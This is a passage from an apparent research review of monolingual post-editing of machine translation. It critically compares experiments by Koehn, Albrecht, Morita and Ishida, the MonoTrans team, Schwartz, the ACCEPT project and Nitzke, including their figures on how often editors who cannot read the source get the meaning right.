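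Some output was too garbled for anyone to repair. In the reference translation of another sentence, the coach had given Keller an important job, but he could not win the match singlehanded, and the American team was made up of "young guards". The machine produced "it's even a fist" and "four young guards at the beginning", which may be the remains of a Chinese saying that two fists are no match for four hands. A student wrote that it was "a fight with" four young guards "at the beginning of their careers". The American Translators Association warns about this sort of guess.

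Other failures did not result from lacking the source text. One student wrote "The western region of india heavy rain killed 43 people", which has the right meaning but is not correct English. Koehn attributes this to lack of care and thinks such sentences explain much of the difference between the students. If so, some students scored lower because they made less effort rather than because they understood less.

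The successes depended on context and general knowledge. In the raw output of one example from Koehn's 2012 slides, a gene was involved "in the improvement in people with prostate cancer risk" and "also reduces the risk" of diabetes. An editor correctly saw that the gene raised the risk of prostate cancer and lowered the risk of diabetes, although the sentence alone suggests that it lowered both. In another example, a bilingual translator wrote about "Munchen-Gladbach", while a monolingual editor recognised the German football club Mönchengladbach.

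### Could the best students match a professional?

Koehn concludes that a monolingual translator who writes well and understands the subject "may be as good as a professional bilingual translator". His main evidence is that, for Arabic, three of the ten students scored about 50%, while the weakest of the three professionals scored 49%.

This comparison favors the students because it sets the best of ten students against the worst of three professionals. Each person also translated only 34 Arabic sentences, so a student's score of 50% had a margin of error of 11 points. The other two Arabic professionals both scored 67%. In Chinese, the three professionals scored between 65% and 67%, while the best student scored 50%. The difference between that student and the professional average is probably too large to be due to chance.

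However, the student who scored 50% in both languages was probably not just lucky, since the next-best Chinese score was 37%. Some people do seem to be unusually good at this work, though the experiment is too small to show how close they come to a professional.

The professionals' low scores also make the results hard to interpret. All three judges who looked at the headline "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead" rejected it, although it means the same as the reference, and Koehn could not tell why. If judges often reject good translations, the students were also better than their scores suggest. If the professionals had made no real mistakes and the judges were equally unfair to everyone, the students' true success rates would be about 57% for Arabic and 42% for Chinese. These are upper limits, because the professionals did make some real mistakes, such as the 243 cm of rain.

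The scores may also make the two groups look more alike than they are, because Koehn did not count failures of wording and errors of meaning separately. If the professionals failed mostly on wording and the students mostly on meaning, a reader could trust the professionals' translations much more than the students', even if their scores were equal.

It is less clear whether bilingual judges would have changed the result. In a related study by Koehn, students who knew French translated French news into English, and bilingual judges who could see the source still passed only about half of the translations. Koehn thought the judges were too harsh and tended to reject half of the versions when shown several for the same sentence. If the judges of the Arabic and Chinese translations did the same, a translation's score depended partly on which others they saw with it.

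Koehn based his point about understanding the subject on the differences between stories. He did not test what the students knew about football, genetics or Iraqi politics, so those differences could also come from how badly the machine had translated each story. Schwartz tested the idea more directly in 2014 by having an expert do the post-editing.

Koehn also did not report how confident the students were in their sentences, so a newspaper using the best student's translations from Arabic could not tell which half of them had failed the test.

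## Giving the editor clues from the source side, 2009 to 2014

The phrase options in Koehn's experiment came from the translation system, so an editor who used them was choosing among its candidate translations. Around the same time, other researchers tried to give editors some of the knowledge that a reader of the source would have. A group at the University of Pittsburgh built a display for breaking a Chinese sentence into parts. Groups in Kyoto and Maryland connected the editor to someone who could read the source but not the translation.

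### The Chinese Room display

*Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users* (Albrecht, Hwa and Marai, 2009) describes a program called the Chinese Room. The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

The editor worked on one sentence at a time and saw the Chinese divided into words, each linked to the English that Google's system had produced from it. One translation began "Two years ago this month", which is fluent English but a mistranslation. The links for this phrase crossed, a clue that "two" and "month" belonged together in the Chinese and that the system had separated them. An editor who couldn't read Chinese could therefore suspect an error that wasn't apparent from the English alone.

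The editor could then look up dictionary meanings. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to determine where each word ends, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The display gave meanings for single characters as well as whole words, and pointing at a meaning highlighted the characters it belonged to. Coloured brackets marked noun, verb and prepositional phrases, and the editor could collapse the unneeded parts of a long sentence.

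If a phrase was still unclear, the editor could select it and have Google translate it separately, which gave a short list of alternatives. The editor could also search for similar phrases in two collections of Chinese text, one with human translations and one from which the program translated examples by machine. A separate tab showed the raw output for the whole passage.

### What the clues were worth

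Eight people who did not know Chinese tested the display on four short passages. Two were news articles, and two were excerpts from a Chinese translation of Jack London's novel *Martin Eden*, which none of the editors knew. Each person edited one article and one excerpt with the full display, and the other two passages with only the raw machine translation. Each method yielded 184 edited sentences. Two bilingual judges scored how much of the meaning each sentence conveyed, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

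| Passage | Raw output | Edited without clues | Edited with clues | Bilingual translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: a new electronic toy | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News: Michael Jordan's knee injury | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Novel, first excerpt | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Novel, second excerpt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| All passages | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Editing without clues closed about 15% of the gap between the raw output and the bilingual translator's version, and editing with clues closed about 37%. Most of the extra gain came from the article about Jordan. The clues made no difference to the article about the toy, where the editors could already guess most of the meaning, and helped only moderately with the novel. Koehn's phrase options had also helped mainly with one sports story.

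Knowing about basketball seems to have helped. Of the four people who edited the Jordan article with clues, the two who knew the sport better scored 0.70 and 0.73, about the same as the bilingual translator. The other two scored 0.46 and 0.57. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits the idea that an expert can make better use of a list of possible meanings than a novice can.

Editors also took longer with the clues, averaging 6.3 minutes per sentence with the display and 2.5 minutes without it. This was partly because they could skip anything too difficult, and they did so more often without clues.

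### Errors the display fixed and errors it did not

The display was most useful when the machine had left words untranslated. In one sentence from the novel, the raw output compared the hero to a frightened horse and continued "as a Lieju Wangbangbian almost Pengfan the piano stool". An editor without clues tidied only the beginning, and the score fell from 0.34 to 0.26. An editor with the display wrote that the hero startled like a horse, "falling back and almost knocking over the piano stool", which scored 0.78.

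Editors could not recover names, with or without the clues. The toy company's spokeswoman was Kasumi Nakanishi, but the raw output called her "SIN-West", apparently because the machine had translated part of her surname (*nishi* is Japanese for "west"). An editor without clues kept "SIN-West". An editor with the display used the clues to guess, wrongly, that she was a spokeswoman named West who was "soon to be Vice President". The judges scored the two versions almost equally, at 0.67 and 0.68, although the invented promotion is more misleading.

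In other cases, the editors noticed an error but the display did not help them fix it. The Chinese character *mei* can mean "beautiful" or "the United States", and the system translated the novel's description of the hero's response to beauty as "sensitive to the United States". Many editors suspected a mistake, but having several clues helped little because they all shared the error. The translation system and the language tools had been trained mostly on news, and neither they nor the searchable examples offered a workable alternative.

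Hermjakob, May and colleagues later built another tool with the same name, for languages such as Uyghur. *Translating a Language You Don't Know In the Chinese Room* (2018) describes its users' translations as perfectly fluent and "nearly adequate".

### Two people with one language each

When a clue is missing, the editor can also ask someone who can read the source. Morita and Ishida (2009), in *Improvement and Performance Evaluation of Collaborative Translation Protocol*, took the idea from a Japanese charity that worked with groups in South Korea, Austria and Kenya. Its online noticeboard translated each post by machine and let members tidy the result. The members could not tell whether a tidied sentence still had the right meaning, and they left unchanged any sentence they could not understand.

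Morita and Ishida gave each person a different job. The person who reads the target language makes the translation fluent. The machine then translates the edited version back into the source language, and the other person checks whether it still means the same as the original.

One of their examples starts with a Japanese sentence meaning that a man needed a week to get over his cold. The exchange went as follows:

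1. The machine produced "He was necessary to correct a cold for 1 week."
2. The English speaker took this to be advice and wrote "He should recover from a cold within 1 week."
3. The machine translated this back into Japanese. The Japanese speaker saw that the meaning had changed, and reworded the original to say that getting over the cold took him a week.
4. The machine translated the new wording as "It took 1 week for him to correct a cold."
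5. The English speaker changed this to "It needs 1 week to recover from his cold."
6. The Japanese speaker read the translation of that sentence and accepted it.

In step 2 the editor introduced a hidden error, and in step 3 someone who knew no English caught it. The final version is still slightly wrong, because the original was about the past.

If the English speaker cannot understand the raw output, the pair can start by rewording the original. For example, the machine translated a Japanese sentence about a man with a paunch as "A stomach has gone out to him." The English speaker asked for another wording, the Japanese speaker wrote that the man was slightly fat, and the machine produced "He's a little overweight."

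Morita and Ishida tested the method on 100 Japanese sentences from a set written for testing translation systems. Three pairs of people translated them into English and three pairs into Chinese, which gave 300 results for each language. An attempt counted as a failure if the pair did not agree on a translation within a fixed number of revisions. The pairs agreed on 70% of the English translations and 62% of the Chinese ones.

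Bilingual judges found that 83% of the agreed English translations conveyed the full meaning, compared with 53% of the raw output. For Chinese, the figures were 91% and 36%. The raw-output figures include the sentences on which the pairs failed, which were harder for the machine too. Morita and Ishida's detailed results allow a fairer comparison using only the agreed sentences.

| Agreed sentences | Raw output fully correct | Final version fully correct |
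|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English (210) | 132 (63%) | 175 (83%) |
| Japanese to Chinese (187) | 87 (47%) | 171 (91%) |

The improvement is still large, especially for Chinese. The method also shows which sentences need a bilingual, as triage does, although 27 of the 90 English failures had been fully correct in the raw output and so did not need one. Of the 300 English results, the pair accepted 35 (12%) that had some fault in meaning, though most of these had lost only a little. For Chinese the figure was 5%. Such errors were far more common in Koponen and Salmi's experiment, but the sentences, languages and judges were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

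Translating back can also conceal an error. *Improving Translation via Targeted Paraphrasing* (Resnik, Buzek and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an English sentence in which two politicians are "locked in a virtual tie". The machine translated "tie" into French as *cravate*, a necktie. If another machine translated *cravate* back as "tie", the English speaker would see nothing wrong. A French speaker would notice the necktie immediately, so each person can catch some errors that the other would miss.

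### MonoTrans

At the University of Maryland, Resnik, Chang Hu and Benjamin Bederson developed a similar method for large numbers of internet users. *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users* (Hu, Bederson and Resnik, 2010) presents the first version, MonoTrans. Its successor, MonoTrans2, replaced the two partners with two crowds and divided the work into small tasks that people could do at any time.

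*The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) describes the tasks. People who know the target language can mark a phrase that looks wrong, write a new translation or vote on the existing ones. The program finds the source words behind each marked phrase and shows them to people who know the source language. These people can reword the phrase or the whole sentence, or explain the phrase with a picture or a web link. They can also vote on translations after reading a machine translation of them back into the source language.

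In the syrup leaflet, an English speaker might mark "who of it are the". The program would highlight *qui ont de la fièvre* for a French speaker, who could replace it with *fiévreux* ("feverish") or attach a picture of a child with a thermometer. The machine would translate the new French sentence, and the picture would appear with the marked English words. An English speaker could then write "children who have a fever". If the machine had dropped the "not", a French speaker reading the English translated back into French would probably notice.

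Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) tested *MonoTrans2* on children's books, using Spanish and German speakers. Two bilingual judges both gave full marks for fluency and adequacy to 68% of MonoTrans2's sentences, compared with 10% of Google's.

The developers still wanted bilinguals to check the results. In a message on the Crooked Timber blog post *Free children's books from around the world* (2011), Bederson wrote that the team planned to have bilinguals "check and finalize" the translations before publishing them in an online children's library. In *Position Paper* (2010), Kronrod, Resnik and colleagues ruled out medical reports and business contracts, which they thought required a qualified bilingual. The syrup leaflet would presumably require one too.

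### The Haitian Creole trial

After the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010, people sent text messages in Haitian Creole to an emergency service called Mission 4636, and volunteers translated them into English. The organisers of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT11) used these messages for their *Featured Translation Task*. The Maryland team entered MonoTrans2 to see how it might work in a disaster with too few bilingual volunteers.

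The team recruited 26 English speakers in the United States and four people in Haiti who spoke no English. Over 13 days, the English speakers worked for 29 hours in total and the Haitians for 15. The team put 1,347 sentences into the system, but only 207 went through the full process, which required at least three candidate translations and at least three votes for the winner.

Official reference translations were available for 136 of the 207 sentences, in two sets. Two English speakers compared each translation with the reference, and a sentence counted as correct only if both gave it full marks for adequacy. It did not have to be fluent, because aid workers mainly need the right meaning.

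| Sentences | Google Translate alone | MonoTrans2 |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (76) | 18 (24%) | 30 (39%) |
| Test set (60) | 15 (25%) | 23 (38%) |

The crowds therefore added 20 correct sentences to Google's 33. This is probably a real improvement, but about six in ten sentences still failed to meet the strict standard after people had discussed them and voted. Some of those sentences may have been good enough to act on, but three votes for a translation clearly did not guarantee that it was correct.

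Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results were worse than for children's books. The messages contained abbreviations and grammatical mistakes, and most were unrelated, so readers could not use one to interpret another. Google's Haitian Creole system was also still at an early stage.

The work was also slow, at about 300 words a day, compared with 800 for the children's books and about 2,000 for a professional translator. The researchers blamed this partly on having few Haitian participants, who had to work from an internet café with an unreliable connection and badly translated instructions. During the real emergency, volunteers who knew both languages had sometimes produced usable translations within ten minutes.

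### New information or more effort?

All these methods gave editors more information about the source, but they also took more time, and some used more people. The extra time and people might have improved the translations even without the information.

The Pittsburgh experiment suggests that information mattered more than the number of editors. Albrecht and colleagues took the best of the four versions of each sentence that editors had made without clues. These averaged 0.54, almost the same as the 0.53 that a typical editor achieved alone with the display. The four editors without clues spent about 10 minutes in total on each sentence, compared with 6.3 minutes for one editor with clues, and someone would also have had to pick the best version every time. Having more editors also helped, since the best of four versions made with clues averaged 0.70.

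The Maryland team studied the same question with a simpler method, in which nobody edited the translation. English speakers marked phrases that looked wrong, Chinese speakers reworded the corresponding Chinese, and Google translated the new sentences. On 49 news sentences, choosing the version that Google scored highest raised the BLEU score from 28.33 to 30.01 out of 100.

Resnik and colleagues then checked whether the improvement came only from having more versions to choose from. They took an equal number of Google's alternative translations of the original wording and used the reference translations to pick the best. The score rose only to 28.47, so the benefit seems to have come from the Chinese speakers' rewording. But the benefit was small, given that human translations scored 49.41, and the comparison used only 49 sentences.

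The method improved meaning more in a pilot study of 11 sentences about water from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers took the most fluent version of each sentence, average adequacy rose from 2.91 to 3.73 on a five-point scale. Fluency rose more, from 2.36 to 3.58, although nobody had rewritten any of the English.

In the Haitian trial, more effort and more information both seem to have helped. Sentences with more candidate translations, or more votes for the winner, improved more in fluency and adequacy. Sentences for which the Haitians had answered more questions improved more in adequacy but not in fluency, which would fit with the answers supplying missing meaning.

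BLEU rose by 4.3 points across all the test-set sentences that anyone had worked on, but by only 2.7 across those that an English speaker had worked on and a Haitian had then seen. The corresponding gains in the development set were 1.5 points and almost nothing. The Haitians' help may still have been useful. English speakers probably asked about the hardest sentences, and some answers may have arrived too late for anyone to use. Better wording also raises BLEU, and an English speaker can supply that without any help.

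Hu, Resnik and Bederson (2014) report in *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation* that all three of their systems, including one for casual website visitors, produced better translations than monolingual post-editing. This shows the value of adding people who can read the source, but not how much of the improvement came from their knowledge of the language and how much from the extra work they did.

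## Subject experts as editors and as a filter, 2014

An editor who knows what a sentence should say has less need of clues about the source. In 2014 Lane Schwartz, a computational linguist, led two experiments relevant to Koehn's idea that subject knowledge can make up for not knowing the source language. In one, eight people edited general news translated from Russian. In the other, one expert who knew no French corrected translations of a French article in their own field and marked the sentences that a bilingual should check.

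### Eight editors and 3,003 Russian sentences

*Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes the US Air Force Research Laboratory's entry in that year's WMT contest. Eight native English speakers corrected a statistical system's translations of the whole Russian-English test set, which had 3,003 sentences from 175 news articles. Seven knew no Russian, and the eighth could read the alphabet and remembered a little from two semesters at university. The editors had no dictionaries or search engines.

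The screen showed the Russian sentence, with lines linking its words to the English ones. The lines helped the editors with word order. When the system had moved a phrase outside the quotation marks or brackets that enclosed it in the Russian, they could follow the lines and put it back.

Several editors said they finished about four articles an hour, or roughly 1,400 Russian words. That would be nearly three times the speed of Koehn's students, but nobody timed the editors.

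A judge who knew no Russian compared each edited sentence with a reference translation and accepted 1,916 sentences, or 63.8%. That is roughly double the rate for Koehn's students, but they edited translations from Arabic and Chinese, which are less close to English than Russian is, and this judge forgave misspelled names.

The judge was also one of the eight editors and had edited 950 of the sentences. The acceptance rate for those was 72%, higher than for any other editor's. For the other seven editors together, it was 60%.

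Bilingual judges later scored the same 950 sentences against the Russian, which showed what the monolingual judge had missed even with a reference to hand. Of the 684 sentences this judge had accepted, the bilinguals found the full meaning in 516, most of the meaning in 146, and serious faults in 22. The judge had also rejected 83 sentences that the bilinguals considered fully correct. Because these mistakes partly cancel out, the difference between the overall rates (72% for the monolingual judge and 63% for the bilinguals) understates how often the individual verdicts differed.

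Schwartz and colleagues emphasise that up to 87.8% of sentences conveyed all or most of the meaning. That figure comes from the same 950 sentences, so it covers only one editor's work, and that editor had the best score of the eight.

The editing improved the translations. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) reports that human judges in the contest ranked the edited entry first of 13. The laboratory's automatic entry, from a slightly different version of the system, came ninth. But nobody scored the raw output for adequacy, so some of the 1,916 accepted sentences may have been correct before anyone edited them.

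### Sentences that were English to begin with

Several editors said they could tell which articles had first been written in English, because the others were much harder to edit. About half of the test set was in fact English news that had been translated into Russian and back. Bojar and colleagues had taken about 1,500 sentences from English news and had them translated into Russian, and about 1,500 from Russian news and had them translated into English.

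Once the organisers had released the original language of each article, Schwartz divided the results accordingly.

| Editor | Sentences | Accepted overall | First written in English | First written in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (also the judge) | 950 | 72% | 78% | 65% |
| 2 | 280 | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| 3 | 476 | 65% | 78% | 52% |
| 4 | 298 | 54% | 62% | 51% |
| 5 | 301 | 64% | 67% | 63% |
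| 6 | 210 | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| 7 | 140 | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| 8 (a little Russian) | 348 | 56% | 72% | 43% |
| All | 3,003 | 64% | 71% | 57% |

With about 1,500 sentences on each side, a 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance. BLEU scores did not reflect this gap and were slightly higher for the articles first written in Russian.

Schwartz suggests that a translator working from English into Russian may keep the English word order, which makes the text easier to machine-translate back into English. Translated text also tends to be simpler. For example, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that Chinese translated from English had a less varied vocabulary than text originally written in Chinese.

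Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, found that judges scored raw machine output higher when its source was a translation, in all 17 language directions they studied. For Russian to English, the difference was at most three points out of 100. The scales are not the same, but this suggests that easier Russian was not the editors' only advantage. The English articles came from outlets such as the BBC, CNN and the Los Angeles Times, and the Russian ones from outlets such as *Kommersant* and *Sport Express*. The editors probably knew more about the events in the English articles and so could guess better.

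Whatever the cause, 63.8% is too optimistic for practical use. The 57% figure is a better guide because people who need a translation from Russian usually have a text originally written in Russian. Earlier WMT test sets also mixed original and translated sentences, so the editing tests of 2009 and 2010 may have overstated how well their editors did. Graham and Haddow (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommend leaving translated source sentences out of test sets.

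### One expert and a French article

For the experiment with an expert, Schwartz chose a paper about machine translation, Besacier's *Traduction automatisée d'une oeuvre littéraire* (2014). It describes using a machine and a post-editor to translate an essay by the American novelist Richard Powers into French.

The paper had 241 segments, mostly sentences but also headings, footnotes and parts of tables. For each one, the expert saw output from Google Translate, Systran (mainly rule-based) and Moses (statistical), and could start from any of the three and combine them.

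Three translations give an editor more information than one. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and one may contain words that another system dropped. In the syrup leaflet, an editor who saw "Do not give" twice and "Give" once would have good reason to stop. The expert's final text was closest to Google's version but differed from it by about 35 word changes per 100 words.

The expert then labelled each segment. Those marked "confident" received no further editing. The rest went to a bilingual post-editor, who checked and corrected them or, where the expert was completely unsure, could translate them from scratch. A separate bilingual judge then scored all 241 segments against the French.

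| Expert's label | Segments | Last edited by | Full meaning | Most of the meaning | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 209 | Expert | 202 | 6 | 1 |
| Verify | 11 | Bilingual | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Partially unsure | 13 | Bilingual | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Completely unsure | 8 | Bilingual | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The expert was right about 202 of the 209 segments they were confident about, which is 96.7% (the paper gives 96.5%). The seven unflagged errors make up 3% of all 241 segments, whereas unflagged errors affected about 37% of sentences in Koponen and Salmi's experiment.

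The last three rows show the quality of the flagged segments only after the bilingual had worked on them, so we can't tell how many the expert had already got right and flagged needlessly. For the same reason, Schwartz's conclusion that an expert can produce completely correct translations over 95% of the time holds only for segments the expert was confident about. The expert correctly finished 84% of the whole paper without help.

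### The seven misses

One of the seven faulty segments opens the paper's abstract. In the French, current techniques make it possible to produce translations whose quality keeps improving, but the expert wrote "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." This sentence is good English, true, and what an expert would expect to read, so a reader has no reason to check it.

Losing the clause does little harm here, and Besacier's own English abstract makes almost the same cut. Schwartz does not print the raw output, so either the expert or a machine could have dropped the clause. The same kind of omission could turn the warning in the syrup leaflet into "Do not give this syrup to children", which is equally fluent and would deprive healthy children of their medicine.

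Another fluent error may have come from the expert's knowledge. In the French, *l'oeuvre* (the literary work) consisted of 545 segments, but the expert wrote "The data". In machine translation papers, a set of segments is usually the data. The judge was arguably too strict, because Besacier and Schwartz (2015) also call it "the test data" in *Automated translation of a literary work*, an English version of the paper.

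Four of the other errors are visible in the English:

- A questionnaire for people who had read the essay begins with questions about "the profile of the player". The French *lecteur* means a reader, but can also mean a disc player.
- Some readers lacked interest "to the most technical of the work aspects".
- The paper presents a translator's remarks "in the state", where the French means "as they are".
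- One sentence begins "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully the content". The French refers to the text "you have arrived at". This was the only one of the seven to score as low as 6 out of 10.

The seventh is a web address. The French version contained a stray space, which the expert's version did not reproduce.

Most of the real mistakes were proofreading failures that a second English reader with no French might have caught. That reader would have had to be careful, because even Besacier and Schwartz, one of whom had written the French, left the sentence beginning "The text you have successfully reproduces" unchanged in the version they published the following year.

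The judge estimated that a bilingual would need about 15 minutes to correct all the inadequate segments. The estimate doesn't include finding those segments, which required the judge to compare every segment with the French.

### How much was due to expertise?

Expertise could plausibly explain the good result, but the experiment had no novice to compare with the expert. It involved one editor and one paper, and nobody scored the raw output. French is also fairly easy to translate into English, and headings and web addresses give an editor few chances to make mistakes. The result can't be compared with the 57% for Russian, because the language, the kind of text, the number of systems and the method of judging all differed, and the expert could pass on anything difficult.

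A sample of 209 segments with seven errors is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, even for this editor working on similar papers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 7%.

An experiment in which the editors could see the source gives better evidence about expertise. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. One group was made up of researchers in that field, and the other of translators, linguists and students. They analysed 24 translations that both groups had edited, and scored them out of 100 by deducting points for errors. The raw output averaged 61.7, the mixed group's versions 77.9 and the researchers' versions 87.2. Based on the published counts, the researchers left about 19% of the machine's errors untouched and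 the mixed group about 37%.

The experts did better mainly on terminology and language, while the translators' versions were more faithful to the meaning of the source. This is a concern for monolingual editing, where nobody can check the meaning against the original. The experts also had an unusual advantage because the researchers had encouraged them to edit translations of their own publications. The translators' group had only four people, and one of them made all the most severe errors.

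### Triage and Nitzke's objections

In their paper on the Russian test set, Schwartz and colleagues proposed triage to reserve skilled bilingual translators for the most difficult sentences. With the French paper, the bilingual post-editor handled only 32 of the 241 segments, or 13%.

Nitzke quotes the proposal and says it should be treated with caution. One objection is that the quality of monolingual work remains uncertain unless someone who knows both languages proofreads it. The French experiment partly answers this by showing that one expert's confidence was well founded. A company could run the same kind of test by having a bilingual check a random sample of the sentences an editor was confident about. This would estimate the editor's error rate on that type of text, but it would not show which of the unchecked sentences were wrong.

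Whether an estimate is enough depends on the user. Jean-Yves Pellegrin, who translates Powers into French, told Besacier and Schwartz that polishing their French text without looking at the English would probably save a huge amount of time, but only with a guarantee that it contained no errors or omissions. Triage cannot give that guarantee. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) proposes a way to choose which machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, should go to scarce experts. The method uses automatic warning signs to rank passages by risk, and is explicitly not meant to certify any of them as correct.

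Nitzke also points out that a bilingual who receives single difficult sentences may lack the context needed to translate them. Three of the 32 flagged segments still had faults after the bilingual had dealt with them, compared with seven of the 209 that the expert kept. That rate is higher, but it is based on only three faulty segments, and the flagged segments were presumably harder to begin with. A simple remedy is to send the bilingual the whole document with the difficult sentences marked.

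Mixed styles are harder to avoid. Nitzke argues that a text becomes less consistent and readable as more people work on it. The French experiment did not test this, because the judge scored only meaning, but the translation of Powers's essay supports the concern. A single post-editor worked through it segment by segment in about 15 hours, and the result was so uneven that it needed another 10 hours of revision. If one person's work can be that uneven, dividing the sentences between two people is unlikely to help. Unevenness matters more in an essay than in a technical paper.

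Finally, Nitzke doubts that an expert would be cheaper than a translator who knows the field. Schwartz did not measure costs in either experiment, and did not report how long the expert took in the French one. A scientist's time may well cost more per hour than a translator's. Triage makes more sense where no suitable translator is available, or where scientists want to read a paper for their own work and would spend time trying to understand the raw output anyway.

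## The same texts edited with and without the source, 2012 to 2016

Schwartz's expert knew no French, so the experiment could not show how much better the expert would have done by reading the original. Between 2012 and 2016, three sets of experiments compared editing the output of statistical systems with and without the source, as Krings had done with rule-based systems.

Two of them came from ACCEPT, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2014 and tried to make machine translation more useful for online communities. ACCEPT wanted editors who knew the subject and wrote the target language well, because bilingual experts were "rare and expensive". Symantec, a project partner, ran support forums in several languages for its Norton security software. Mitchell and colleagues recruited volunteers there for a pilot study in October 2012. *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing*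 (Germann, Mitchell and Roguet, 2014) described a second forum study and one with texts about medical aid and baby care. Nitzke ran the third set at the University of Mainz in 2012 and published the results in 2016.

The designs differ in ways that affect how much each comparison can show.

| Study | Same texts with and without the source? | Same people? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | No, but similar ones | Yes, apart from one who left | One author per language, not blind |
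| Germann and colleagues, forum posts | Yes | No | Three forum users, who did not know who had made each version |
| Nitzke | Yes | Yes | Nitzke |

### Forum users editing into German and French

In the pilot, four editors for German and four for French corrected forum questions and answers that the project's own system had translated from English. Each editor first worked on eight short texts without the English and then on four others with it. A program had grouped the texts by features such as length and range of vocabulary to make the two sets alike. The German editors saw 75 segments without the source and 28 with it, and the French editors saw 70 and 29.

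The results show how often the editors' combined scores for a segment were better or worse than the score for the raw output.

| | German, no source | German, with source | French, no source | French, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency improved | 67% | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Comprehensibility improved | 57% | 64% | 49% | 63% |
| Fidelity improved | 43% | 56% | 67% | 64% |
| Fidelity got worse | 28% | 20% | 15% | 11% |

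Seeing the source made almost no difference to fluency in either language. It seems to have helped the German editors with fidelity, but not the French ones.

However, these samples are too small to show that the two languages really differed. *Community Post-Editing of Machine-Translated User-Generated Content* (Mitchell, 2015) gives German fidelity figures of 32 segments out of 75 and 16 out of 28, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The French result is just as uncertain. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points in favour of working without the source to 18 points in favour of having it, a range that includes the German gap.

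Other features of the pilot could have widened the German gap. One German editor dropped out after the eight texts without the source, so only the figures for editing without the source include this editor's work. This editor was the weakest of the four, improving fidelity in 13% of segments and harming it in another 13%, and had rated their own English and their knowledge of Norton products at 2 out of 5. The remaining editors had also had more practice by the time they saw the English source.

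The instructions also differed. When editors worked without the source, they were told to make the text clearer and more fluent, based on how they interpreted it. When they had the source, they were told to aim for the correct meaning and check that nothing had been added or left out. Some of the gain in fidelity may therefore have come from the instructions rather than from access to the source.

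Editors who had the source could still misread it. One forum user had asked, "Any ideas where I (or my wife) might have picked these fun things up?" An editor who could see the English wrote the German for "No idea where my wife got those things from." This was more faithful than the raw machine translation, but much less faithful than the other editors' versions.

The volunteers disliked working without the source. According to Mitchell, the poor raw output frustrated them, some asked to see the English, and they left some segments, and occasionally a whole text, unedited.

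### The second forum study

Germann and colleagues used a better design for comparing the two conditions: within each language direction, everyone edited the same segments, but only some could see the source. Thirteen volunteers, some from the forums and some Symantec employees, edited 30 segments each. Six worked from English into French and seven from French into English.

Three forum users who knew both languages well then rated the results. They read each translation before its source and scored the translation from 1 (incomprehensible without the source) to 4 (nothing needs changing).

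| Editing into | Editors with the source | Editors without the source | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.73, 3.52, 3.51 | 3.19, 3.15, 3.13 | 3.09 |
| English | 3.60, 3.56, 3.17 | 3.52, 3.38, 3.10, 3.04 | 3.13 |

Among editors working into French, everyone who could see the source did better than everyone who could not. If the source made no difference, the chance of this result would be one in 20. Editors with the source raised the average score by 0.50 points, while those without it barely improved the text, with a gain of 0.07.

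Editors without the source did not score lower simply because they made fewer changes. One French editor without the source made about 31 changes per 100 words, more than anyone else in the study, and scored 3.13. An editor with the source, who could check what the sentences were supposed to mean, made about 27 changes per 100 words and scored 3.73, the highest score of all.

The results for English are less clear. Two editors without the source scored slightly below the raw output, but by at most 0.09 points, which is less than the score would fall if one segment in 30 dropped from the top rating to the bottom. Another editor without the source scored 3.52, almost as high as the two best editors who had it, and two of the four editors without the source did better than the weakest editor with it.

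Germann and colleagues conclude that monolingual post-editing is useful if the editor knows the subject and the language well enough. That may be right, but the study did not test either kind of knowledge, so it does not show why this editor did well. The project also did not rule out that the editor knew some French.

### Cholera, baby massage and the paraphrase tool

For the other study, Germann and colleagues paid 16 people, most of them students at the University of Edinburgh, to correct English translations of two French documents. One was a Doctors Without Borders report on the cholera outbreak in Haiti, and the other was a manual on baby massage. The researchers had looked for people familiar with medical terms, but few terms in the texts needed special knowledge.

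The editors differed widely in how fast they worked and how much they changed. Among the 14 who finished all 4,241 words, the fastest took three hours and the slowest almost nine. One left 195 of the 266 segments untouched, while another left only 27. They had all received the same advice to change as little as possible but as much as necessary, and each had to decide what was necessary from the English alone.

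A few segments took up much of the time, often because the editors were searching the web. Several looked up "Plumpy'Nut", a brand of peanut paste for treating severe malnutrition, and many had to work out the acronyms in the cholera report. They also complained that the editing program had removed the formatting, which made headings and bullet points hard to recognise. This is a bigger problem for editors who see only the translation, because they can easily mistake an unformatted heading for a broken sentence.

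The project had also built a tool to help editors who worked without the source. When an editor highlighted a phrase, the tool translated it again using a stock of paraphrases and listed the best alternatives. Each editor could use the tool for half of the study.

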